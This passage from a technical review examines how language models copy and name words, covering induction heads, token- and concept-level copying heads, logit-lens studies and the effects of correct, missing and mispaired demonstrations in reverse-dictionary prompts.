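Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue a sequence the way it went before. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of B:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Suppose that the model splits "blicket" into the tokens "bl", "ick" and "et", and has already produced "bl" after the last arrow. It can find the next piece in two steps:

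1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector at "ick", on the left of the arrow, now records that "bl" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "bl" gives most of its weight to positions whose record matches "bl". That leads it to "ick", and it raises the probability of "ick" as the next token.

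The same two steps lead from "ick" to "et". An ordinary model with only one layer cannot do this, because the second step uses the result of the first. Neither step depends on which tokens are involved. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that knowledge of language does not help it predict the second copy.

The first token of "blicket" is harder to explain. At the last arrow, a plain induction head would raise the probability of "hammer" and "crepe", the tokens that followed the earlier arrows, and both are wrong. The model also has to infer from the demonstrations that the answer repeats the word to the left of the arrow.

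*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined how Llama3-70B, the main model in the 2025 reverse-dictionary paper, follows rules of this kind. Each prompt contained short sequences of random tokens in which the third item repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). After two examples, the model completed a third sequence correctly 95% of the time. A repetition prompt is much like an ABA prompt in which B is always the arrow.

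Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of heads. Heads in the early layers compare the items in each example and represent each one by its role, such as "same as the first item". Heads in the middle layers use the examples to predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers then find the item with that role in the unfinished sequence and raise its probability. In the "blicket" prompt, that item would be "bl".

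When Yang and colleagues disabled the most important heads in any one of these groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Across all the heads in the model, scores for the middle group's role correlated only weakly with scores for ordinary induction (0.13). So repeating "blicket" probably involves more than the simple induction rule. But the model can do all of this without using the word's meaning, since the researchers chose their tokens at random.

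### Models that copy badly

Copying is very useful to a model during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that an induction head could in principle have predicted nearly a third of the tokens in their training text, because the same pair of tokens had already appeared nearby. They trained one model with 1 billion parameters normally and a second without rewarding it for predicting those tokens.

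After 5,000 training steps, the second model repeated random sequences correctly only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. The researchers also trained a third model, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random, and it scored 93.5%. The second model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens the researchers ignored, rather than how many.

But the second model was about as good as the ordinary model at tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. At the end of training, it averaged 19.5% on 34 of these tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers came from copying, because a demonstration happened to have the same answer as the query. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such demonstrations, the second model scored higher, at 22.1% to 15.1%.

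The answer to a reverse-dictionary task is also not in the prompt, although this task was not among the 34 tasks. The models were small and scored low, so their results are little evidence of how well a large model would do without copying. But the results do suggest that a model can learn to produce answers from what it knows without first becoming good at copying.

Models can also be built with a separate component for copying, as in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026). On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads outside the copying component, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

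### A second route for whole words

A model has another way to copy real words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, compare it to reading. Psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that goes straight from a written word to its meaning. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could evidently still get from a written word to its meaning, but not to its sound.

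Feucht and colleagues argue that language models have two similar routes for copying. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the "blicket" example. Concept-level induction heads copy a whole lexical unit, such as a word or name made of several tokens.

The search for concept-level heads used prompts that begin with random tokens, followed by a word such as "waxwing" (a kind of bird), which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w". The model can copy "ax" from the first half. In an altered version, different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is nothing to copy.

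The researchers then ran the altered prompt but replaced the output of one head, at the token just before the final "w", with that head's output from the original prompt. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax". A head that carried only the next token would help with "w", so one that helps with "ax" presumably carries more of the word. If c₂ is the second token of a word or name c, then

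concept copying score of head h = average over c of [P(c₂ | altered prompt, with h's original output) − P(c₂ | altered prompt)].

The average covers 1,024 items, taken from the subjects of factual statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". The token copying score is the same calculation with random tokens in place of the word, and it measures the probability of the next token instead of the token after that.

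Feucht and colleagues calculated both scores for every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Few heads scored highly on both. Token-level and concept-level heads also gave weight to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-level heads gave most weight to "window" and the concept-level heads to "ane". By the last token, the model has processed the whole word and can represent it as a unit.

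Each head had only a tiny effect on its own, though. The top concept-level head in Llama-2-7B scored about ten times higher than the next one, but it raised the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Disabling many heads together gives more convincing evidence.

### Disabling one route at a time

For this experiment, Feucht and colleagues wrote "vocabulary list" prompts. Each has a numbered list of ten words, then a second list with counterparts for the first nine, and the model has to fill in the tenth. One prompt translates French words such as "chiens" and "flocon" into English ("dogs" and "flake"). Other prompts ask for synonyms, antonyms, the same words in capitals, or the same words again. In the nonsense version, the model has to repeat strings of random tokens such as "ence Camer".

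To disable a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output on ordinary text. They disabled more and more heads of one kind, starting with the highest-scoring, and checked whether the first token of the answer was still correct. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Task | Without token-level heads | Without concept-level heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
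| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Putting words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in some of the other models. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling concept-level heads also made nonsense copying worse. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling either kind of head reduced performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia was trained on much less text (0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others), so its two routes may not have fully separated. Olsson and colleagues had also found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that both copied random tokens and helped to translate.

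When Feucht and colleagues used only single-token words, disabling concept-level heads did less damage to translation. Many common nouns are a single token, so a model can repeat the whole word by copying the next token.

The most important result for the repetition task is that Llama-2-7B could still copy English words after losing either kind of head. It could copy them without the heads it needed for synonyms and translation, so repeating a real word does not require its meaning. But the experiment does not show which heads the model relies on when it has both, so it may still use the concept of "crepe" when it repeats the word.

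Models seem to use the second route even during plain copying. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 of Llama-2-7B's token-level heads and had it copy a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". In the same condition, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short piece of Python code in a more compact form that did the same thing. If the models had been copying only token by token, disabling those heads should have led to gibberish or unrelated text.

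These are single examples, and others were less impressive. When the models had to write out a whole list of English words without those heads, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B reproduced none of the words. In the main experiment, nine of the ten answers were already in the prompt, which made the task much easier.

### What the concept-level heads carry

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether these heads carry something more abstract than spelling. They took the outputs of the top concept-level heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often translated the Spanish word into Chinese instead, which means the inserted outputs had changed the meaning of its answer but not the language. For example, if the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

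*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests that concept-level and token-level heads use different parts of a word's vector. It tests adding and subtracting vectors, such as subtracting "Greece" from "Athens" and adding "Egypt" to try to reach "Cairo". For capital cities and family words, this worked best with the part that concept-level heads use. The part that token-level heads use worked well for changes of form, such as "quick" to "quickly".

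*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to pronouns. A model can choose a pronoun by recalling which one the text has linked to a particular person, or it can repeat the most recent one. Disabling the concept-level heads greatly reduced accuracy, so these heads seem useful well beyond vocabulary lists.

"Concept" has a fairly limited meaning in this work. A representation that lets a model produce the word for "child" in several languages is clearly more than a string of letters, but it might contain little of what people know about children.

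### Meaning in the middle layers

A different way to look for meaning during repetition is to check which words a model seems to be considering before it settles on an answer. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, did this for the three sizes of Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They used a repetition task in Chinese, German, French and Russian, with four demonstrations. They also used a fill-in-the-blank task with two demonstrations, which in English looks like this:

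```
A "___" is used to play sports like soccer and basketball. Answer: "ball".
```

The fill-in task is close to a reverse-dictionary task. Wendler and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see which next tokens were likely at each layer. The model itself converts only the top-layer vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens does the same with vectors from earlier layers.

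In the fill-in task, the English translation of the correct word became likely around the middle layers, and the word in the right language overtook it near the end. The English translation also rose first, but less strongly, when the task was to repeat a German, French or Russian word, even though Wendler and colleagues call this task "purely syntactic". If a model were repeating the German word "Blume", for example, "flower" would become likely first.

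This is surprising if the model is only copying, because "flower" does not appear in the prompt and an induction head that copies "Blume" piece by piece would not make it more likely. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need some understanding of meaning to recognise that the task is to copy. Splitting words into pieces may also contribute. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose at least as early as that of its English translation.

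Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, built on these tasks to compare copying and filling in blanks in Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, listed here from least to most multilingual. Each task had 414 prompts, in six languages. At every layer, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the correct word in a given language.

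In both tasks, the signal was weak in the early layers and clearest in the late ones. In copying, the signal for the word in the prompt's language rose higher and more sharply in the late layers. In the fill-in task, the peaks were lower and the probability was spread over more languages, especially in Llama-2-7B and Aya-23-8B. Bayazit and colleagues explain that a model can rely on a word form already in the prompt when copying, but to fill in a blank it has to retrieve a concept and then find a word for it.

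That explanation is plausible, but lower peaks could have simpler causes. The copy prompts had four demonstrations and the fill-in prompts only two. A blank can also have more than one good answer. One of Wendler and colleagues' sentences describes something "often given as a gift" that "can be found in gardens", which fits "rose" as well as "flower". A model that understood this sentence perfectly could still reasonably split its probability between the two words. A sharp peak for the copied word means the model is confident about the answer, and it could be confident whether or not it had also processed the word's meaning.

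Bayazit and colleagues also warn that such readings depend on the probe, the method used to interpret a model's vectors. On ordinary text, the logit lens, which reads vectors out as tokens, indicated much more English than a probe that checks which language's typical vectors a given vector most resembles. In the two models they followed through training, the probes rarely agreed on the main language at any stage. The researchers could not tell which probe was right because the true answer is unknown. They did not use the second probe on the copy and fill-in prompts, so the evidence for a difference between those tasks comes only from reading out tokens.

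This warning also applies to the English phase that Wendler and colleagues found, because the logit lens may exaggerate the amount of English in the middle layers. But a general bias towards English would favour all English words, whereas repetition specifically raised the translation of the word that the model was about to repeat. That is hard to explain unless the model had processed something about the word's meaning.

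Word repetition is an imperfect comparison for the reverse-dictionary task. Xu and colleagues used the names of real objects in their repetition prompts, and the resulting vectors still contained enough information to sort many of the objects into categories. Repeating invented words like "blicket" would be a stricter comparison, because those words have no meaning for the model to retrieve.

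## Do a model's internal states differ between naming a described object and repeating a word?

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared the two tasks in 15 models. They gave each model 24 demonstrations and a query in each format, then recorded the vector at the last arrow, just before the model answers. They also recorded two baseline vectors from inputs that did not yet call for an answer. One came from the word by itself, and the other came from the end of the description, before the model had processed the arrow.

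The researchers checked whether the vectors for similar objects were close together, and whether a simple classifier could predict an object's properties from its vector. Directly comparing the numbers in vectors from two different prompts would not reveal much, because they would differ anyway.

### Sorting objects into categories

To measure closeness, they used nearest-centroid categorisation. A category's centroid is the average of the vectors of its members. The method assigns each object to the category with the nearest centroid, using the cosine distance between vectors u and v:

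distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

Suppose that each vector had only two numbers:

| Object | Category | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| crepe | food | (3, 1) |
| pancake | food | (5, 2) |
| bread | food | (3, 2) |
| hammer | tool | (1, 3) |
| saw | tool | (1, 5) |

To classify the crepe, the method averages the other foods, which gives a food centroid of (4, 2). The tool centroid is (1, 4). The crepe's distance is 0.01 from the food centroid and 0.46 from the tool centroid, so the method correctly labels it as food. Repeating this for every object gives the accuracy, the share of objects labeled correctly.

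Xu and colleagues did this with 1,112 objects in 18 of the THINGS categories, such as animals, furniture, weapons and parts of a car. They left out categories with fewer than ten objects and objects that belonged to several categories. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The method learns only the averages, so a high score means the vectors for objects of one kind already point in similar directions.

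These are the results, with the highest repetition scores at the top:

| Model | Description ⇒ word | Word ⇒ word | Word alone | Description alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 90.4% | 87.1% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.5% | 86.7% | 60.7% | 73.7% |
| Falcon-RW 7B | 90.4% | 86.2% | 55.9% | 75.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 90.7% | 84.7% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| Phi-2 | 91.4% | 84.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
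| Pythia 6.9B | 90.7% | 84.4% | 59.9% | 72.6% |
| MPT 7B | 90.3% | 81.9% | 39.8% | 75.5% |
| Falcon-RW 1B | 89.1% | 81.1% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | 89.2% | 80.0% | 60.4% | 72.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 89.7% | 78.0% | 57.9% | 69.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 90.6% | 78.0% | 31.5% | 56.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 90.6% | 71.5% | 68.4% | 58.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 88.0% | 65.8% | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 89.0% | 44.0% | 60.9% | 67.6% |
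| LLaMA-13B | 89.5% | 38.0% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Average | 90.1% | 75.5% | 58.4% | 69.4% |
| Median | 90.4% | 81.1% | 60.4% | 72.1% |

The reverse-dictionary vectors did better in every model, so the internal states do differ, but the size of the difference is less clear. Xu and colleagues write that repetition scores range from about 60% to 85%, but their table shows a range of 38.0% to 87.1%. Two models with very low repetition scores, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA2-7B, widen the average gap between the tasks to 14.6 percentage points, while the median gap is 8.4.

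For LLaMA2-13B the gap is 3.3 points, or about 37 of the 1,112 objects. Xu and colleagues used this model to illustrate the difference between the tasks, which they described as "qualitatively notable". They plotted its vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a flat surface and tries to keep near neighbours together. Such plots are useful for spotting clusters, but they can make a small difference look large.

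The repetition scores also vary inconsistently among similar models. In the LLaMA2 family, the larger model scored 87.1% and the smaller one 44.0%, but in the original LLaMA family the smaller model scored higher. If copying in general produced poorly organised vectors, the results would probably be more consistent.

The reverse-dictionary scores, by contrast, stay between 88.0% and 91.5%, although the models differ greatly in how often they find the right word. Pythia 1.4B named fewer than half of the objects correctly, but its vectors still put 88.0% of them in the right category. A model that answers "pancake" instead of "crepe" has still identified the object as food. Categorisation is therefore much easier than naming, and a high score does not mean that the vector identifies the exact object.

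Xu and colleagues also tested two sets of vectors that do not depend on a prompt. FastText, which has one fixed vector for each word, scored 77.9%. SPoSE, which researchers derived from people's judgments of how similar objects are, scored 85.9%. The repetition vectors scored higher than FastText in 11 of the 15 models, though in two of them by only 0.1 points, and higher than SPoSE in three. This suggests that in most models the vector before a repeated word carries considerable information about meaning.

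### Predicting an object's features

The other test used features that people had listed for everyday objects, such as "live under water", which is true of a jellyfish but not a butterfly. Xu and colleagues removed features that applied to fewer than 20 objects, which left 257 features and 388 objects.

For each feature they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that calculates the probability that an object with vector h has the feature:

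P(feature | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Unlike the nearest-centroid method, the classifier can learn to use some of the numbers in the vector and ignore others. The researchers divided the objects into ten groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other nine, so the test objects were never among those used for training.

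They reported two measures. The F1 score combines precision, which is the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, which is the share of the objects with the feature that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen object with the feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen object without it. Guessing would give 50%.

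AUC and F1 can give different results. Suppose a classifier for "live under water" gives 0.45 to a jellyfish, 0.40 to a shark, 0.20 to a butterfly and 0.10 to a hammer. It ranks both sea animals above the other objects, so its AUC is 100%. But if only scores above 0.5 count as "yes", it labels neither sea animal "yes" and its F1 is 0. This can easily happen with rare features, because a classifier trained on few positive examples tends to give every object a low score.

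Averaged over the 15 models, the results were:

| Vector | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Description ⇒ word | 80.5% | 96.3% |
| Word ⇒ word | 77.1% | 96.2% |
| Word alone | 71.0% | 93.5% |
| Description alone | 69.1% | 94.2% |

The reverse-dictionary vectors had the higher F1 in all 15 models, by 0.5 points in Phi-2 and up to 12 points in Pythia 1.4B. The repetition vectors had the higher AUC in nine models, but by at most 0.5 points. So the classifiers ranked objects about equally well with either kind of vector, but made more mistakes with the repetition vectors in yes-or-no decisions.

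FastText's fixed word vectors scored 76.3% on F1 and 95.1% on AUC, close to the averages for repetition. Much of the information about an object's properties therefore comes with the word itself, and a model's internal states could contain it even if the model doesn't use it. The repetition scores don't show that a model uses the fact that jellyfish live under water when it repeats "jellyfish".

### Present but arranged differently

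Xu and colleagues conjecture that repetition vectors contain detailed information about objects, but that the vectors for similar objects are not necessarily close together. The best evidence comes from LLaMA-13B, whose repetition vectors put only 38.0% of the objects in the right category but had an AUC of 96.8% for features.

The earlier example shows how this is possible. Suppose each vector had a third number, unrelated to category, which was 6 for the crepe, hammer and saw and 0 for the pancake and bread. The food centroid would be (4, 2, 0), the tool centroid (1, 4, 6) and the crepe (3, 1, 6). The crepe's distance would be 0.54 from the food centroid and 0.13 from the tool centroid, so the nearest-centroid method would classify it as a tool. The first two numbers would be unchanged, so a trained classifier could still tell food from tools by giving the third number a weight of zero.

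There is related evidence from LLaMA2-7B, the other model with a very low repetition score. In the word sums of *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China", the model's raw vectors led to the right word 47% of the time. The researchers then multiplied each vector by a matrix made from the 80 attention heads that do most to copy whole words:

L = Σ O_h V_h

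where O_h V_h represents the information that head h takes from a vector and passes on. With this matrix, accuracy rose to 80%. A version of it that kept only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions worked just as well.

So distances between raw vectors can greatly understate how much a model represents about meaning. But the vectors in this experiment came from words in short phrases such as "She travelled to Athens", not from the arrow in a repetition prompt. Applying the same matrix to the repetition vectors and sorting the objects again would be a more direct test of the conjecture.

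The choice of distance measure may also have affected the scores. In 2025, Xu and colleagues noted that cosine similarity is sensitive to outliers, such as the third number in the example. They adopted rank correlation as their main measure because it depends only on the order of the numbers in each vector. Nobody seems to have recalculated the 2024 repetition scores with rank correlation. If LLaMA-13B's score rose from 38.0% to near 80%, the most striking difference between the tasks would be mainly due to the measure.

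Another possible reason for the difference is that the 2024 vectors came from the top layer, where the model is about to produce a token. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the vectors in Llama-2-70B align with those the model uses to score possible next tokens. When the model translated into Chinese, this measure stayed around 20% until about layer 70 of 80 and then rose to 30%. They suggest that the last layers discard information that the model does not need for choosing the next token.

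To repeat "crepe", a model only has to predict the first piece of the word at this point, perhaps "cre", which could also begin "crescent". After a description of a crepe, several foods may still be likely answers. A vector that makes "pancake" and "tortilla" likely as well as "crepe" would probably be close to the food centroid. If this is right, part of the reverse-dictionary vectors' advantage comes from the model being less certain of the answer, and the gap might be smaller in the middle layers. By 2025 Xu and colleagues had switched to the second-to-last layer, but for categorisation they compared their vectors with ready-made word vectors rather than with vectors from repetition.

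### Different inputs as well as different tasks

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two tasks differ in their inputs as well as in what they require of the model. A description often contains a word for a broader category, such as "pancake" in the definition of "crepe" or "ruminant" in the definition of "giraffe". The vector could end up near those of other foods or animals simply because the model has just processed such a word.

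Descriptions also remove ambiguity. The test puts the two kinds of "bat" in different categories, but a repetition prompt ending in "bat" is the same for both. With the same demonstrations, the model must therefore produce the same vector for both. The nearest-centroid method can classify at most one correctly from that vector, but could classify both correctly from descriptions.

The effect of ambiguity may be fairly large. In the 2025 categorisation test, which used 962 objects and 23 categories, FastText scored 77.86%. DeConf, a set of vectors with a separate vector for each meaning of a word, scored 85.13%. This increase of about 7 points is close to the median gap between the reverse-dictionary and repetition vectors in 2024. But DeConf also uses WordNet's information on how meanings are related, so resolving ambiguity probably accounts for only part of the increase.

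The description-only baseline partly addresses this problem. The vector at the end of the description scored only 56.8% to 75.9%, and it did worse than the repetition vector in 13 of the 15 models. If the words in a description were enough to produce well-organised vectors, this vector should have done well too, so something about reaching the point where the model has to give a name clearly matters.

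But words benefit from the arrow too. The average scores can be arranged by input and position:

| Input | On its own | At the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 58.4% | 75.5% |
| Description | 69.4% | 90.1% |

The score is 17 points higher at the arrow than on their own for words, and 21 points higher for descriptions. Descriptions outscore words by 11 points on their own and by 14.6 points at the arrow. Without LLaMA-13B and LLaMA2-7B, their lead instead falls at the arrow, from about 12 points to 9.

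For most of the models, the difference in input could account for the whole difference between the tasks. The two exceptions are harder to explain this way. In LLaMA-13B, words and descriptions scored exactly the same on their own but differed by more than 50 points at the arrow.

This calculation is rough because gaining a point is harder at 90% than at 60%, and because the vector at the end of a description may be a poor measure of what the model has understood. At that stage the model is predicting the text that comes next, which is not yet the name. In the version without demonstrations, "can be called as" follows the description, so the model has to produce a name. The vectors in that version scored 79.7% on average, about halfway between the description alone and the full reverse-dictionary prompt.

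The study also does not report how often the models repeated the word correctly. If LLaMA-13B often failed to do so, its score of 38.0% would be weak evidence about successful copying. Frequent failure seems unlikely after 24 demonstrations, and the high feature scores suggest that the vectors did identify the objects. Still, it would have been easy to check this and to compare the two tasks using only the objects that a model got right in both.

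### Cleaner comparisons

A better experiment would vary the input and the task separately. Here is one way to do it, using a sofa as the example:

| Input | Copy the answer | Retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word | sofa ⇒ sofa | sofa ⇒ couch |
| Description | a long soft seat with a back [sofa] ⇒ sofa | a long soft seat with a back ⇒ sofa |

The 2024 study compared only "sofa ⇒ sofa" with the unmarked description. If having to retrieve a word organises the vectors, "sofa ⇒ couch" should score much higher than "sofa ⇒ sofa", although the input is the same. If the description organises them, the prompt with the marked word should score well even though the model can copy the answer. Many objects have no good synonym, so a larger test could use translations instead, such as "dog ⇒ chien".

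Several studies have made such comparisons, but none used the marked-word prompt or sorted the resulting vectors into object categories. For example, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B needs its concept-level heads to translate a word but not to copy it. The input was a word in both cases, so this is good evidence that the task affects how a model processes a word.

They also studied "function vector" heads, which carry information about the task. When they moved the outputs of these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian, but the meaning of its answer stayed the same. The vector at the arrow probably contains information about both the task and the object, so a model's vectors for "name this" and "repeat this" could differ even if it represented the crepe the same way in both.

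Wendler and colleagues also tested translation. When the answer was in Chinese, the English word rose in probability before the Chinese one in both translation and filling in a blank, but not in repetition. Translation was therefore more like filling in a blank from a description, even though it starts from a word, as repetition does.

That suggests the need to retrieve an answer matters more than the type of input. However, a simpler explanation is that the Chinese word could become likely earlier in the repetition prompt because it is already there to copy. The results also show only which words were likely at each layer, and a model could go through the same sequence of likely words whether its vectors were well or badly organised.

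A model asked to translate a word could also copy it, so translation is not a pure test of retrieval either. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracks both possible answers through a model's layers and finds signs that they compete until the translation prevails in the outermost two layers. A vector from an earlier layer of a translation prompt might therefore partly reflect copying.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, examined the vector at the word itself instead of the one at the arrow. They used translation prompts and definition prompts. They took the vectors at the last token of a word such as "book" from several prompts in different languages, averaged them, and inserted the average into a definition prompt in place of the vectors for another word. Llama 2 7B then wrote a definition of a book. The researchers used a separate program to measure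 how similar in meaning the model's definitions were to dictionary definitions.

The definitions were about equally good whether the inserted vectors came from translation prompts or definition prompts, and were comparable to those the model wrote when given the word. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model builds similar representations of a concept for both tasks. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's success, because the model used the inserted vectors to write definitions. But both tasks involve the word's meaning. Repeating the experiment with vectors from a repetition prompt would test whether a model also forms a usable representation of a book when it only has to repeat the word "book".

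## Is the model inferring the concept, or continuing the pattern in the prompt?

A model's answers may depend on the solved examples in the prompt as well as on the description. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing the examples, and also by pairing the examples' descriptions with the wrong words. In 2025 they put the query's own description in the prompt, followed by a wrong answer, so that copying and inference would lead to different answers.

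### Without demonstrations

Without demonstrations, a prompt reads "a small very thin pancake can be called as". The 15 models named about 40% of the THINGS objects from such prompts, compared with about 65% after 24 demonstrations. Accuracy was 25.2 points lower on average without demonstrations, with losses ranging from 19.6 points for Mistral 7B to 33.0 for Falcon 7B.

Demonstrations might teach a model to get from a description to a name, or they might only show it what an answer should look like. The models found two in five names without any demonstrations, so they must already have had much of this ability. Format could account for many of the names they missed. For example, a base model that continues the sentence with "a crepe in French cooking" has found the word but fails exact matching. Xu and colleagues noticed this kind of wordiness when they gave three of the models plain-language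 prompts on a different task, and reverse-dictionary demonstrations made the answers more precise.

The wording of the prompt probably matters too. Falcon 7B did better than Falcon-RW 7B with demonstrations but worse without them (39.5% to 45.6%). Falcon 7B is unlikely to have learned about fewer objects, so it may just perform worse with the phrase "can be called as", which is not standard English. A better phrase might have narrowed the gap between results with and without demonstrations for all the models.

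The models' internal vectors also suggest that format matters more than ability. Without demonstrations, the models named far fewer objects, but their vectors contained almost as much information about the objects. Classifiers predicting the objects' features from these vectors had an average AUC of 95.9% without demonstrations and 96.3% with them. Some of this information comes straight from the words of the description, since the vector at the end of the description alone scored 94.2%.

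### Demonstrations with the wrong words

In the mispaired condition, each demonstration has a random word that belongs to none of the demonstrated objects:

```
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒ umbrella
a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa ⇒ scissors
a small very thin pancake ⇒
```

The correct answer is still "crepe". Whether a model gives it depends on how the model uses demonstrations. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways. In task recognition, a model works out from the demonstrations what kind of task it faces and then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up the link between inputs and answers from the pairs themselves. If a model uses only task recognition, the pairing makes no difference:

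p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Suppose the demonstrations pair descriptions with object names that have nothing to do with them. A model that ignores the pairing, and uses the demonstrations only as a set of descriptions and a set of object names, would answer the query with "crepe". A model that uses the pairing might instead answer with an unrelated word, such as "lantern".

The table shows how often each model gave the right word, with the highest mispaired scores at the top. The last column is for a similar condition, discussed below.

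| Model | No demonstrations | Correct pairs | Mispaired | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW 7B | 45.6% | 67.8% | 54.5% | 40.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.6% | 60.1% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Pythia 12B | 31.1% | 63.8% | 46.3% | 33.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 16.2% | 46.5% | 35.0% | 24.3% |
| Falcon-RW 1B | 29.1% | 51.9% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Phi-1.5 | 28.1% | 52.1% | 6.6% | 26.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.9% | 52.4% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
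| LLaMA-7B | 47.3% | 70.9% | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.0% | 77.6% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 39.5% | 72.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 49.5% | 73.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 50.0% | 73.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 57.2% | 78.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MPT 7B | 50.5% | 70.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2 | 40.8% | 65.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

LLaMA2-13B's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 0.1% when the 24 demonstrations paired descriptions with unrelated words. The same model named most of the objects after correct demonstrations and more than half after none, so the drop is not evidence that it lacks the concepts. After 24 mismatched pairs, a good predictor of text should give a low probability to the correct word, such as "crepe". The drop shows that LLaMA2-13B uses the pairing in the demonstrations and does more than recognise a dictionary task.

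The vectors at the arrow also retained some information about the objects. LLaMA2-7B named only 1.0% of the objects correctly in this condition, but the nearest-centroid method put 72.8% of them in the right category. The figure for LLaMA2-13B was 57.6%, and guessing would get about 6%. Much of this information could have come from the words of the description.

Xu and colleagues do not report which wrong words the models gave. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) measures the "copy rate", the share of answers that repeat the label of the most recent demonstration. The same measure would show whether LLaMA2-13B was repeating the word from the last demonstration or producing a new one.

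Pythia 6.9B scored 47.0% with wrong pairs, compared with 60.1% with correct demonstrations and 30.6% with none. Wrong pairs cannot teach a model the right link between descriptions and words, so 16.4 of the 29.5 points gained from correct demonstrations could have come from other things, such as the format and the fact that every answer names an object. The same calculation gives 62% of the gain for Pythia 1.4B, 46% for Pythia 12B and 40% for Falcon-RW 7B. In these four models, about half of the benefit of demonstrations does not depend on their being correct. In the other 11, any such benefit was smaller than the harm from the wrong pairs.

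It is not clear why only some models collapse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more easily misled, but Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, fell to 0.1% while Pythia 12B kept most of its accuracy. The amount of training text might matter more. Falcon-RW 7B scored 54.5%, while Falcon 7B, which was trained on far more text, scored 1.7%. But Pythia 2.8B also collapsed, unlike the other Pythia models. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, so models might differ in which is stronger when training stops.

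### The permuted condition

Xu and colleagues also shuffled the words across the whole dataset, so that the query's description was also paired with a new word. They describe the scoring inconsistently. In the main text, they say that an answer had to match the randomly assigned word. But in the appendix, they treat a high score as a sign that a model can still perform the original task, which makes sense only if the original word counted as correct.

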